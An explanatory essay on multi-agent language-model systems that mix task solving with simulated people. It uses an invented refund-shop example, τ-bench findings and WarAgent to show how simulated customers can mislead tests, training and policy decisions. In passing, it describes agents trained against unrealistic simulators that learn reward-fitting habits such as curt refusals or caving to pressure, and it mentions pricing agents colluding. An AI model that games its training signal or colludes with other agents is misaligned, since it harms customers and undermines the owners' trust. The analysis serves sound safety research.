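# Language-model agent systems that both solve tasks and simulate people, and whether the two categories still sort safety questions

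## The two survey categories and the systems that fit both

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of programs, each driven by a large language model, that exchange messages and act in a shared setting. Surveys usually sort these systems by whether they solve tasks, such as writing software, or simulate a world, such as a small town or an epidemic. Developers now combine the two, which makes the categories harder to apply. For example, a company may test or train its customer-service agent on simulated customers, or ask a few hundred of them how they would react to a new rule. This raises the question of how much knowing a system's category still helps in judging whether it is safe.

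### Agents, roles and environments

A large language model is a program trained on a lot of text to continue the text it is given. A language-model agent combines such a model with software that carries out its output as commands, such as searching a database or running code, and feeds the results back for the next step. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) defines these agents as models that reason, act and interact. It adds that an agent has a degree of autonomy, whereas an ordinary model only responds to input.

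Most agents in a group also have a role prompt, a written instruction on whom to play and how to behave. It may be a single sentence, such as "You are a software tester", or a page about the job, habits and opinions of an imaginary shopkeeper. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents*, find three sources for these prompts: a designer writes them, another model generates them, or researchers build them from existing data, such as the records of real users of a film-rating site.

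The environment is everything outside an agent that the agent can observe or change. For most language-model agents it is other software, though for a robot it may be a kitchen. *A Survey on LLM-based Multi-Agent System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides the environment into tools that carry out an agent's instructions, rules that set how agents may communicate and act, and an intervention interface that lets a person or a supervising program read the system's state or stop it.

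A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method that developers use to compare systems. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring rule returns a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that choices that led to more reward become more likely.

### How the surveys divide the field

Guo and colleagues sort the applications of multi-agent systems into "problem solving", which other authors call task solving, and "world simulation". Their problem-solving category includes software development, teams of robots, science experiments, and debates in which agents argue over a question until they agree on an answer. World simulation includes societies, games, psychology, economics, recommender systems, policy making, and the spread of disease.

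The survey gives a different reason for using many agents in each category. In task solving, a complex job needs several kinds of expertise, so designers give each agent one speciality and have the agents work together. In simulation, the main reason is that language models are unusually good at playing roles, and a believable world needs many roles and viewpoints.

Both categories use role prompts, so a role prompt does not show which category a system belongs to. In MetaGPT, a system for writing software, agents act as product managers and engineers and follow the written procedures of a human workplace. The roles divide the labour, and an engineer agent need not behave like a real engineer as long as its code runs. In the best-known simulated town, 25 agents go about their days, and the aim is for them to resemble people. Guo and colleagues come close to making this difference the criterion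 when they discuss benchmarks. Those for problem solving mostly measure planning and reasoning, while those for simulation measure how well the simulated world matches the real one, or serve to analyse how the agents behave. A slightly sharper version of their distinction is that builders judge a task-solving system by whether its output is correct or useful, and a world simulation by how closely it resembles the people or society it models.

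The two categories also differ in how agents communicate. Task-solving agents mostly cooperate. In software development, they are usually arranged in layers, and each agent talks mainly to those in its own layer or the next. MetaGPT adds a shared message pool, where agents post their work and subscribe to messages relevant to their role. Communication in simulations is more varied. Agents often talk directly to one another, and in games such as Werewolf, where some players have to hide their identities, they alternate between cooperating, arguing and competing.

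The two categories also differ in the feedback agents receive. A programming agent learns from the code interpreter that its program has crashed, a robot learns that the cup has not moved, and a debating agent gets criticism from its opponents. In science experiments, Guo and colleagues give human experts the central role, because experiments are expensive and the models sometimes invent facts. They write that some simulations give agents no feedback, because the researchers want to analyse what happens rather than improve the agents' planning. This is at most a tendency, since every simulation in the survey's own table has some feedback from other agents or from the environment. The same table lists a system for improving financial trading under world simulation, although its agents deal with a real market and a trader would presumably judge it by its profits.

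Later authors have kept the broad division. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still separates social simulation from task collaboration, and Plaat and colleagues separate teams with assigned roles from open-ended simulated societies. However, surveys disagree about where particular systems belong. Chen and colleagues add a third category for systems that evaluate or train agents, and *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) lists role-playing and simulation alongside cooperation as typical uses.

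Guo and colleagues' table groups systems by "motivation", meaning what the builders wanted, and they make no claims about risk. They treat difficulties, such as a false statement spreading from agent to agent, as problems of multi-agent systems in general rather than of either category. Anyone who concludes that a system is safer because it is "only a simulation", or more dangerous because it solves tasks, goes beyond the survey.

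The division is older than language models. In *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning*, Durfee explains that distributed problem solving presumes a problem and some expectation of what counts as a solution. For example, a team of programs designing a car must produce one with four wheels and an engine that fits the engine compartment. The agents split the problem, assign the parts, solve them and assemble the results. Durfee largely assumes that the agents are willing to cooperate, for instance because they were designed to work together, and asks how they can do so competently. Agent-based social simulation begins with a society that somebody wants to understand. In *Agent Based Social Simulation*, Davidsson (2002) places it at the overlap of agent-based computing, the social sciences and computer simulation, and values it for experiments that would be impossible in reality. *Agent-based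 computing from multi-agent systems to agent-based Models* (Niazi and Hussain, 2017) notes that agent design and simulation go together throughout the field, but in completely different ways in different branches. Davidsson had already described a use that joins the two traditions. Because many technical systems involve people, a developer could model the human users as software agents and evaluate the system on them.

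### Hybrid systems

Language models have made Davidsson's suggestion easy to carry out, and the result fits neither category well. A hybrid system serves one of the two purposes but depends on a component built for the other. In the cases that matter most for safety, the system's purpose is to solve a task, and it depends on a simulation of people. The simulated people are proxy agents, which are agents meant to behave as a particular person or kind of person would. A simulated user is a proxy agent that plays the customer or user a task agent talks to.

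A system is hybrid if its result would be wrong when the simulated people behaved unlike the people they represent. Role prompts alone do not make a system hybrid. MetaGPT, for example, is a task-solving system because its result does not depend on whether its engineer resembles a real one. The fidelity of a simulation is how closely the simulated people match the real ones. The sim-to-real gap, a term from robotics, is the difference between what an agent does with simulated people or systems and what it does with real ones.

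Hybrid systems come in three kinds, according to what the simulated people are for.

- *To test a task agent.* In τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer of an airline or a shop while the agent under test tries to deal with the request. TheAgentCompany does something similar with a whole simulated firm.
- *To train a task agent.* Chen and colleagues describe a simulated hospital in which doctor agents work through tens of thousands of cases in a few days, which would take a human doctor years. They list it under simulation, though what it is meant to produce is a better doctor agent.
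- *To reach a decision.* Guo and colleagues expect simulations of policy making to help policymakers foresee the consequences of their choices. One of their examples puts agents on an island whose town has a water-pollution crisis, with a township head, an adviser and residents. The exercise becomes hybrid once a real official relies on it.

Chen and colleagues say that a test result is reliable only if the virtual environment stays close to the real one, and that agents are fit for use outside their training environment only if it closely mirrors the real one. They treat this as one requirement, consistency with reality. Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, find that training and testing have different requirements. They argue that a simulated user for training should act as a real user would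 at each point in the conversation, while one for testing should yield the same measured performance that real users would. In their experiments, some simulators did better than a rival on one of these objectives and worse on the other.

### One refund conversation, used three ways

In this invented example, an online shop gives refunds within 30 days of purchase and store credit for faulty goods within 60. Its agent can look up orders and issue refunds or credit. The developers prompt a second language model to play a customer who bought a kettle for €48 40 days ago, finds that it no longer heats, and wants the money back.

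The simulated customer states the order number, the date and the fault in its opening message and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order, explains that the refund period is over and offers €48 in credit. The simulated customer thanks the agent and accepts. The shop's database shows a credit of €48 and no refund, as the rules require.

When simulated conversations are used to score an agent, a checking program compares the database with the correct end state and records a pass or fail, as τ-bench does for each task. Suppose the shop's agent passes 90 of 100 such conversations and the shop puts it to work. Real customers forget the order number, confuse two purchases, or get angry at the refusal and ask for a manager, and the agent sometimes gives in and pays out cash. With them it gets 70 of 100 conversations right. The agent is the same in both counts, so the error is in the measurement.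 The shop can fix it by measuring again with real people, provided it does so before relying on the agent.

This kind of error has turned up on τ-bench itself. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in place of the language models. The simulated customers were too cooperative, which pushed the agent's success rate above what it achieved with humans. They supplied their information up front, and when the agent made a mistake they tended to change course quietly where people objected. Subtracting a fixed amount from the agent's score would not correct the error, because its direction can vary with task difficulty. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that on the benchmark's retail tasks, tests with simulated users overestimated the agent on moderately difficult tasks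 and underestimated it on hard ones.

It also matters what the shop wants the score for. Bernard and Balog imagine two agents that score 0.1 and 0.2 with real users. One simulator estimates 0.05 and 0.8, and another estimates 0.15 and 0.25. Both rank the agents correctly, so the shop could use either to choose between them. But if it wanted to know whether the better agent was good enough to use, the first simulator's estimate of 0.8 would badly mislead it.

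**As a training reward.** Now the developers count a pass as a reward of 1 and a failure as 0, and run the conversation many thousands of times with other goods and dates. In Bernard and Balog's account, the reward for a turn has the form *R*(*s*, *a*, *u*, *s′*), where *s* is the state of the conversation, *a* the agent's action, *u* the user's action and *s′* the state that follows. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the expected sum of these rewards, with later ones counting for less. Because the user's action affects both the reward and the situation the agent faces next, the best behaviour can differ between populations of users.

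In the shop's training runs, the simulated customer always accepts credit after one refusal. The agent therefore never faces a second demand, and its reward never depends on how it would handle one. It may well settle on a curt refusal, because that earned a reward of 1 every time. The fault is now in the agent, which carries it into every later conversation. A test with the same simulated customers would miss the fault, because they never make a second demand. A test with real people would catch it, but the developers would then have to retrain the agent.

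How often a simulated customer argues back depends on the model that plays it. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares real and simulated replies in chatbot conversations where the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user had said. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, while the assistant's stance affected another GPT-based simulator and two Claude simulators about as much as it affected real users. An agent trained against the first simulator would meet about as much resistance when it agreed with the customer as when it refused.

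The shop's managers use simulated customers to decide whether to cut the refund period from 30 days to 14. They run the conversation with 1,000 simulated customers under each rule and ask at the end whether the customer would buy from the shop again. Under the 30-day rule, 940 say yes, compared with 930 under the 14-day rule. The managers conclude that the change would lose them almost no customers and adopt it. Over the following year, a tenth of their real customers leave, many of whom had never written to the agent.

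The mistake here is in the new rule, which the agent may apply perfectly. A better agent would only apply it more consistently. The rule binds every customer, including those who took part in no conversation, simulated or real. This mistake is also harder to detect than the other two. A program can check whether a refund reached the correct end state, but it has no such state to check for an answer about future loyalty, and when sales fall the managers will have several other possible explanations. There is some reason to distrust positive answers from simulated customers in particular. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than people did in a survey that included willingness to use the agent again, although that survey concerned the agent and not a company's rules.

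Bernard and Balog do not discuss decisions, but their reasoning extends to them. The managers need the simulation to show what difference the new rule makes. If simulated customers overstated their loyalty by the same amount under both rules, the managers would still make the right choice. But simulated customers who were accurate on average under the old rule could entirely miss the effect of the new one. A good record in testing or training would therefore not be enough to justify using the simulated customers to make this decision. In 2002, when simulated people were much simpler programs, Davidsson wrote that predicting the consequences of a particular social policy by simulation is usually difficult, though simulation can help to analyse and understand what is going on. On that advice, the managers might have used their thousand conversations to collect objections to the 14-day rule,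 and then put those objections to some real customers.

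## The case that the split still sorts safety questions

The case for keeping the two-way split is that a system's purpose determines what counts as success, and systems that succeed in different ways also fail in different ways. A task-solving system does harm by acting badly or unreliably, for example by paying out money that a shop should have kept. A world simulation does harm when it leads people to false conclusions about other people. A hybrid system contains components of both kinds. On this view, the split still works for hybrids as long as reviewers apply it to each component instead of the whole system, and ask the safety question that suits that component.

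No single author makes this whole argument. Recent papers on the limits of social simulation support the steps about purpose and failure. The step about taking hybrids apart is a reconstruction, and so is the application to safety, since these papers are mainly about good science. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) even say that "boundary" means the limits of what a simulation can support, not a safety guardrail. Their findings bear on safety because people sometimes act on what a simulation seems to show.

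### What counts as success

Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, come closest to saying that a model's purpose determines what counts as success. They estimate how well language-model agents suit each of seven modelling purposes taken from earlier work by Edmonds. The agents get the best rating, "strong", for social learning, which includes training and role play, and the worst, "weak", for explanation, which means finding the mechanism that produced an outcome. They get a "mixed" rating for prediction because they can predict what an individual will do in a well-defined situation but are too unstable to forecast a whole system.

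These ratings are judgements, though a thought experiment supports the low one. It starts from the Bass model, a standard account of how a new product spreads:

*f*(*t*) = [*p* + *q* · *F*(*t*)] · [1 − *F*(*t*)]

*F*(*t*) is the share of people who have adopted the product by time *t*, and *f*(*t*) is the rate at which new people adopt it. The number *p* stands for outside influence such as advertising, and *q* for the influence of people who already have the product. If *p* is 0.01 and *q* is 0.15, adoption starts at 1% of the population a year and reaches 4.25% a year when half the population has the product. A researcher can raise *q* to see how much word of mouth speeds up adoption.

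Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing the formula with 100 language-model agents who talk about the product, among them an enthusiast called Novy and a traditionalist called Stony. One short conversation has to represent a year of Stony's life. Left alone, the two would chat about the weather, so the modeller has to set the topic and the length. If the modeller tells Stony to count the neighbours who own the product, this restores the old rule and makes the conversation unnecessary. Stony also has to stay in character for decades and yet change his mind in a believable way. At the end the modeller has an adoption curve and a huge amount of text, but no *p* or *q* to adjust. Even if the agents sounded entirely human throughout, the modeller therefore has no good way to find out why the curve has its shape. Zeng and colleagues did not build this model, so the exercise shows what difficulties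 to expect but not how far good engineering could reduce them.

Success at a task can even conflict with success at simulation. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), a paper on simulated negotiations, distinguishes solvers, which look for the best move, from samplers, which should reproduce the whole spread of moves that people make, including the poor ones. A model that negotiates better than people may therefore simulate them poorly, and anyone choosing a model for simulation has to test whether it reproduces that spread.

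The two standards are easy to mix up. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists cases in which simulated behaviour diverged from human behaviour. In one, assigned personas accounted for less than 10% of the variance in human annotations, which is a result about fidelity. In another, GPT-4 earned a trading return of 28%, compared with 39% for human traders, which is mostly a result about how well GPT-4 trades. If it had earned 60%, it would have been a better trader than the humans without being any more like them.

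### How simulations mislead

Wu and colleagues give the most evidence on how simulations go wrong. They argue that language models tend to act as an "average persona", because training rewards common ways of writing and suppresses rare ones. In one experiment, GPT-4 played a game in which each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. The numbers it chose most often, 33, 50 and 66, were also the most popular among people, but it chose other numbers much less often than people did. A researcher could use this result to say which guesses are popular, but not what proportion of people choose each number, and still less how a particular player reasons. Wu and colleagues think that if the model's average is also wrong, we may learn nothing about people from the simulation.

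Wu and colleagues also reviewed 21 studies to see whether researchers check for this problem. Fourteen compared simulations with human behaviour, and all of these looked at averages. Only nine looked at the spread, and seven of those found less variety in the simulation than among people. The studies came from leading conferences and highly cited work, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. Still, a matching average can hide serious errors. Wu and colleagues cite a comparison of ChatGPT's answers with a large American election survey. The simulated answers came close to average opinion, but sometimes they would have led researchers to the opposite conclusion about how opinions relate to other characteristics.

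How much variety a simulation needs depends on what it is used to study. Wu and colleagues mention a language-model version of Schelling's model of segregation, in which neighbourhoods separated even though the agents were rather alike. Low variety is a bigger problem in research on market dynamics or how opinions polarise, where a few unusual people can change the outcome.

Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, agree that an agent can sound like a voter without deciding like one. They add that much of what happens in a society depends on its institutions, and that the same people may behave quite differently under another voting rule or recommendation algorithm. A simulation that consists only of agents exchanging messages leaves these influences out. Li and Tao argue from existing literature and run no experiments.

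They say task performance is not their main concern, and they exclude agents built for software development. Yet their overview of simulation methods includes groups of agents that write software, such as MetaGPT. So even researchers who rely on the split find it hard to apply to whole systems, which is a reason to apply it to components.

The most detailed scheme comes from Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, who reviewed 74 recent studies. The gap in their title opens when flaws in a language model turn into flaws in individual agents and then spread through the agents' interactions. The simulated society can end up looking plausible while giving little evidence about a real one. For example, models trained to be agreeable may produce a consensus that real people would never reach. Taillandier and colleagues propose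 several measures of this process, which they have not yet applied. They divide the uses of language-model agents into four tiers:

- *Games and interactive training.* The agents are very useful here, because participants mainly need a plausible and engaging partner. Designers still have to guard against invented facts.
- *Exploration.* Researchers may use the agents to come up with hypotheses if the same pattern recurs across repeated runs, reworded prompts and different models, and if they can then test it on real people.
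- *Explanation.* Claims about causes require a conventional simulation with explicit rules, in which the language model handles only limited parts of the agents' decisions.
- *Precise forecasts.* Current methods do not support exact predictions of election results or policy effects, because the output depends too much on the wording of prompts, on chance and on biases in the training data.

All four tiers fall under world simulation. The same simulated town program may be harmless as a game and dangerous as the basis for a housing policy. Anyone who uses the two-way split for safety therefore has to ask both whether a system is a simulation and what conclusions people will draw from it.

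### Checking the refund system part by part

In the refund example, a reviewer would ask whether the agent applies the shop's rules correctly with the customers it will meet, and whether the simulated customers behave like real ones in the ways that affect the result.

When the shop uses the conversations as a test, the developers can find the problem by asking the second question. If they compared the simulated customers with transcripts of real ones, they would see that the simulated ones were too cooperative, a tendency that *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) traces to the models' training as assistants. They would then know, before the agent dealt with any real customers, that its score of 90 out of 100 was doubtful.

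The comparison has to cover more than averages. Suppose that 80 of 100 real customers accept the first refusal and the other 20 repeat their demand five times each, an average of one repeat per customer. A hundred simulated customers who each repeat their demand once have the same average. An agent that pays out cash at the third repeat would pay 20 of the real customers and none of the simulated ones.

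For training, the developers have to make this comparison beforehand, while they can still add simulated customers who persist.

The split helps most with the managers' decision to shorten the refund period. A reviewer who treated the whole arrangement as a customer-service system would test the agent, find that it applied the 14-day rule perfectly, and approve. Examining the components separately would show that the managers based their decision entirely on the simulated customers. They relied on a difference of ten answers in a thousand, the kind of precise forecast that Taillandier and colleagues place in their lowest tier.

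Li and Tao warn that simulations often fail to distinguish the existence of information from people's awareness of it, which helps explain what the managers missed. Every simulated customer had discussed a refund with the agent before answering the question about loyalty, but many of the real customers who left had never written to the agent and may have learned of the rule from a friend or at the checkout. More realistic conversations would not have helped, because the simulation left out the ways most customers learn of the rule. The managers could have looked for evidence from an earlier rule change. Using the simulation only to collect objections would count as exploration, provided the same objections came up with other prompts and models.

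### When both parts pass and the combination fails

One objection is that two components can each pass their own check and still fail together. Suppose the agent does well with real people, and the simulated customers closely resemble the ones in the shop's transcripts. The developers then train the agent further on these simulated customers. By chance, the agent sometimes calls the store credit "a final goodwill gesture", and the simulated customer always accepts at once. Training makes the phrase more frequent until the agent uses it in every conversation. The shop's rules entitle these customers to the credit, so real customers resent the suggestion that it is a favour, and they argue. Neither check could have revealed this, because the agent rarely used the phrase before training and the shop's human staff never did.

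*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) supports the general point, since it finds that the choice of simulated user directly shapes the assistant that real people later use. Taillandier and colleagues found something similar in preliminary experiments with simulated people. Agents that were cooperative alone, or in groups running on the same model, sometimes changed their behaviour when mixed with agents running on other models. Taillandier and colleagues acknowledge that the results need replication, but conclude that testing single agents cannot be enough to establish safety.

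They also warn of "physics washing", in which an exact model of the physical surroundings makes people trust an untested model of human behaviour. The shop's database could have this effect. It records whether each conversation ended in a refund or a credit, so "90 out of 100" looks like a precise fact about how the agent will do with customers.

A defender of the split can reply that such failures call for an additional check on the combination but no change to the classification. Taillandier and colleagues do not make this reply, but they sketch such a check, which so far is only a design. In their example, simulated farmers decide how much to irrigate during a drought. Researchers would compare the model of the water supply with river measurements, and the farmers' simulated attitudes with surveys. Real farmers and water managers would then review the simulated decisions without seeing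 the language model's justifications for them. Next, the researchers would compare total water use with meter readings and satellite images, and repeat the simulation with a simple rule in place of the language model. If both versions produced the same totals, the language model would have added nothing to the explanation. Finally, they would check that a severe water shortage changes the farmers' behaviour and that a small change in a prompt does not disrupt the whole system.

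The shop could do much of this cheaply. After each round of training, it could test the agent with a few real people and with simulated customers that run on a different model. It could also replace the simulated customer with a script that gives the order number and accepts whatever the agent offers. If the agent also scored about 90 with the script, the developers would know the simulated conversations had tested little more than whether the agent could look up an order and apply the right rule.

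The reply works, but it makes the split less useful than it first appeared. A reviewer can't learn from either category what to look for in the combination. The refund system also pairs a task-solving agent with a simulated customer in all three uses, so the categories don't show which check is urgent. To know that, the reviewer has to find out whether the simulated customers' answers go into a score, the agent's training or a rule that binds everyone.

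## The case that the split hides safety questions, and the schemes offered instead

If reviewers are to use a system's category to decide which checks to run, they should agree on the category. Researchers who survey the field often classify the same system differently, and their disagreements are the published part of the case against the two-way split. The rest of the case is an argument about what happens when one component of a system depends on another. That argument is a reconstruction, because the researchers who propose other ways of sorting systems mostly do so for their own purposes and do not attack the split.

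### One system under several labels

ChatDev writes software through a role-played company, in which language-model agents act as chief executive, designers and programmers and take a program from design through coding to testing. Guo and colleagues classify it as problem solving. Gao, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation*, use the same company as an example of a virtual environment, alongside a simulated town and a simulated recommender system. Their table lists what each system simulates, and the entry for ChatDev is "cooperative task solving". Mou, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *From Individual to Society*, call ChatDev a "scenario simulation", and put it in the same category as a simulated hospital for doctor agents, the trading system TradingGPT, and Sotopia, in which agents act out social encounters.

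The labels may differ simply because two of these surveys are about simulation, so they present whatever they include as a simulation. ChatDev also does imitate a company. The difference would do little harm if the labels corresponded to facts that matter for safety, such as whether an agent's actions affect anything real.

Whether a system is classed as problem solving or world simulation is a poor guide to whether it touches the real world. Guo and colleagues also record the surroundings in which agents act. A "sandbox" is a virtual setting that people have built, "physical" means the real world, and some agents have no surroundings apart from one another. ChatDev, a problem-solving system, works in a sandbox, while TradingGPT, which they count as world simulation, has a physical interface. In the table as a whole, problem-solving systems are more likely to have a physical interface, but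 only three of the eleven do. TradingGPT is the only world simulation that has one.

Reviewers could not simply use the interface column instead. Guo and colleagues explain "physical" with robots that sweep floors and pack groceries, and they do not say whether the trading agents place orders with real money. Gao and colleagues divide environments into virtual and real, but they count as real both an agent that browses actual websites and a simulated economy whose agents represent workers and consumers. Only the browsing agent can affect anything outside the experiment. Gao and colleagues also label a simulated war's environment "real", while Guo and colleagues record no environment for it.

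### A success rate for a simulated war

A success rate can mean different things for task-solving systems and simulations, even when they share a table. *A Survey on AgentOps* lists success rates for a range of agent systems, including 88% for ChatDev on a set of software tasks and 33.83% for SWE-agent, a programming agent, on a set of coding problems. The last row lists the same war simulation, WarAgent, with a success rate of 45.89% for the Second World War.

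The figure comes from *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023), in which researchers had language-model agents play the countries. Each agent received a profile of its country's leadership, armed forces, resources and history. The researchers disguised the names, so that the model would not simply recall what had happened, and set off the simulation with an event such as the invasion of Poland. After six rounds they compared the wars that the agents had declared with the historical ones, using the Jaccard index:

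*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

*A* is the set of simulated wars and *B* the set of historical wars. The index divides the number of wars that appear in both sets by the number that appear in at least one. For September 1939 the researchers counted three historical wars: Britain against Germany, France against Germany, and Japan against China. If the agents produced the two wars against Germany and added one between France and Italy, two of the four distinct wars would appear in both sets, and the run would score 50%. With GPT-4 playing the countries, the average over seven runs was 45.89%.

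The 46% score measures fidelity, not how often WarAgent did its job. The weaker model GPT-3.5 scored zero, although a world war broke out in every run. The 46% is also only one of three fidelity scores. For the same war, GPT-4 reached about 74% on alliances and 75% on mobilisation.

*A Survey on AgentOps* takes the modest success rates as a sign that faults often keep agent systems from completing their tasks. That is a reasonable inference for the coding systems, but a war simulation can run to its end without any fault and still match history badly. Trying to fix the poor match could also spoil the simulation. When the WarAgent researchers removed the disguises and told the agents to replicate the historical record, GPT-4's score for alliances in the First World War rose from about 78% to 97%, but the agents were now reciting history. Their score for declarations of war fell because they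 included wars from later in the conflict.

The example is a single row in a survey about other matters, and anyone who had asked whether WarAgent should be correct or lifelike would have caught the mistake. This partly supports the split. But the example also shows that researchers who know the categories do not reliably apply them when they choose a measure.

### When one check depends on the other

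Reviewers can agree on every label, check each component, and still miss a fault in a hybrid system. The agent's success may depend on the simulation resembling real people in a particular respect, and harm can follow if it doesn't. Checking task performance alone or resemblance alone won't identify that respect.

A small calculation with the refund shop makes this concrete. Suppose again that 80% of real customers accept a first refusal and 20% insist, while among the simulated customers 98% accept and 2% insist. Suppose also that a simulated customer of either type behaves just as a real one of that type would. The amount by which the test overstates the agent is then

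error = Σₖ [*Q*(*k*) − *P*(*k*)] · *v*(*k*)

where *k* is the type of customer, *P*(*k*) its share among real customers, *Q*(*k*) its share among simulated ones, and *v*(*k*) the percentage of conversations with that type that the agent gets right.

An agent that gets 95% right both with customers who accept and with those who insist scores 95% with simulated and real customers, so the error is zero. A second agent gets 95% right with customers who accept but only 20% with those who insist. It scores 93.5% with the simulated customers (0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 20) and 80% with the real ones (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 20). The same simulated customers are therefore good enough to test the first agent but not the second, which gives in under pressure.

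Simulated customers that pass a fidelity check with one agent may therefore fail it with another. Bernard and Balog come close to this conclusion when they require a simulated user for testing to yield the same performance as real users would, since performance is always measured for a particular agent. The calculation also shows that inaccurate simulation can be harmless. If the agent does equally well however customers spell, the shop does not need to simulate their spelling accurately.

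Training on these simulated customers would make matters worse, because it would fit the agent to the simulation's error. Each point gained with customers who accept adds 0.98 to the simulated score, while each point lost with customers who insist subtracts only 0.02. Training would therefore favour a change that gained one point with accepting customers even if it lost almost 49 points with insistent ones. With real customers, the same change would do net harm once the loss passed four points. One or two such changes would turn the even-handed agent into one that fails most insistent customers.

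The defence of the split already deals with this in principle, through the condition that reviewers should ask whether simulated customers behave like real ones *in the ways that affect the result*. But that condition is hard to meet, because to learn which ways affect the result, reviewers have to know how the agent does with each type of customer, including types the simulation hardly ever produces, and they have to find out again whenever the agent changes. The split is still useful as a list of a system's parts, but it is risky as a checklist with two separate boxes. A reviewer could tick "93.5% correct" and "each type of customer is realistic" and approve an agent that fails one real customer in five.

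### Sorting by use or by size

One remedy is to give the mixed cases their own category. Chen and colleagues add a third category for systems that evaluate or train agents. They argue that fixed benchmarks test too narrow a range of abilities, whereas a group of interacting agents can vary the test and make its answers harder to leak beforehand. They describe such a group as an environment that gives rewards, which developers can use to score an agent or improve it.

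That describes the shop's first two uses of its simulated customers very well, and it leads the reviewer to ask where the rewards go. It doesn't cover the managers' decision about the refund period, in which nobody scores or trains an agent. It also groups tests with training, although a bad test gives the shop a wrong number while bad training makes the agent itself worse.

The extra category doesn't settle how to classify the material either. Chen and colleagues' chapter on task solving uses the simulated town and the game Werewolf to illustrate how to measure performance. Their requirement that a virtual environment match the real one appears in the chapter on simulation, even though it matters most for tests and training.

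Mou and colleagues sort by how many people a simulation represents and how closely it has to represent each of them. They distinguish three types:

- *Individual simulation* imitates one person or one kind of person, without interaction between agents.
- *Scenario simulation* puts a small group with a goal into a particular situation, such as a software project, a debate or a court case.
- *Society simulation* lets a varied population interact, to see what develops.

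As the population grows, variety matters more and the exact portrayal of each member matters less. This helps a reviewer decide what sort of fidelity to demand. It also shows that the managers' poll repeats one small scenario 1,000 times rather than simulating a society, because its simulated customers never talk to one another.

The scheme leaves out whether anyone acts on the result. "Scenario simulation" covers agents that write code for use, agents that trade and agents that only converse, so a reviewer who knows only the type cannot tell which of them could do damage. Gao and colleagues' division of simulations into physical, social, cyber and hybrid domains has the same gap. A simulated city counts as hybrid because it combines streets, social life and online networks, regardless of whether a mayor relies on the simulation.

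### Sorting by what crosses the boundary

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) start from the connection between the agents and everyone else. They describe markets in which AI agents trade with one another, which they call sandbox economies, along two dimensions, origin and permeability. Origin is whether somebody built the market deliberately, for example for safe experiments, or it grew up by itself as more people used agents. Permeability is how much the market and the world outside can affect each other.

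Tomašev and colleagues think present trends lead roughly to an unplanned, fully permeable market, in which AI agents take part in the ordinary economy. They worry about a crash like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. A similar crash among AI agents could spread to people's savings and jobs if the boundary were open enough. A separate currency for agents might slow the spread. They do not want to seal the boundary completely, because agents that could not deal with people or ordinary businesses would be useless. They add that no single actor controls permeability, since it results from the choices of many.

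They do not discuss simulated customers, but the idea carries over. The shop's simulated customers appear to be sealed off, since none of them can buy a kettle or receive a real refund. Yet the results get out in all three uses, through the test score, the trained agent and the new refund rule. A reviewer who asks about permeability has to trace each of these exits, and an exit may be a manager reading a report as well as a network connection. Tracing them shows what is at stake more clearly than the label "task solving" or "simulation" does.

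Origin can still be a useful distinction even though the shop built all its simulations on purpose, because people can come to rely on a simulation in ways nobody planned. A company might start polling simulated customers out of curiosity, then gradually stop asking real ones without anyone deciding to.

Permeability does not measure whether the results that get out are right. An accurate poll and a very inaccurate one affect the shop's real customers through the same managers. Low permeability can also conflict with accuracy. To make the simulated customers more realistic, the shop would have to feed them transcripts of real conversations or test the agent on some real people, and either step opens the boundary further. A reviewer who aimed only for low permeability would prefer a sealed simulation, even if its customers did not resemble real people.

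### Sorting by how agents fail together

A different approach is to classify the failures and leave the systems unsorted. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, ask what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. This gives three ways to fail:

- *Miscoordination*: agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. Two of the shop's agents might both compensate the same customer because neither knows what the other has done.
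- *Conflict*: agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when two customers' assistants wreck a deal that would have suited both.
- *Collusion*: agents cooperate where people want them to compete. The pricing agents of rival shops might keep prices high.

Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that can lead to these failures, including private information, feedback loops, and training or selection pressures that favour bad behaviour. Their scheme covers dangers that the two-way split misses, because a task-solving agent can work correctly for its owner while colluding with a competitor's agent.

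The refund shop fits the three failures badly. Its simulated customers are too agreeable because they imitate people poorly. This looks a little like collusion, but they have nothing to gain from it. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some multi-agent risks come more from agents' incompetence or vulnerability than from their goals, and the shop's problem is of this kind. The factor of training pressures would help with the agent that learns to be curt, especially as they recommend evaluating agents with varied partners. The scheme offers very little for the managers' poll, since no agent in it pursues a goal that could clash with another's. Hammond and colleagues do call for studies of how well tests and simulations match real use, but they treat fidelity more as a condition for good evidence about risk than as a source of risk.

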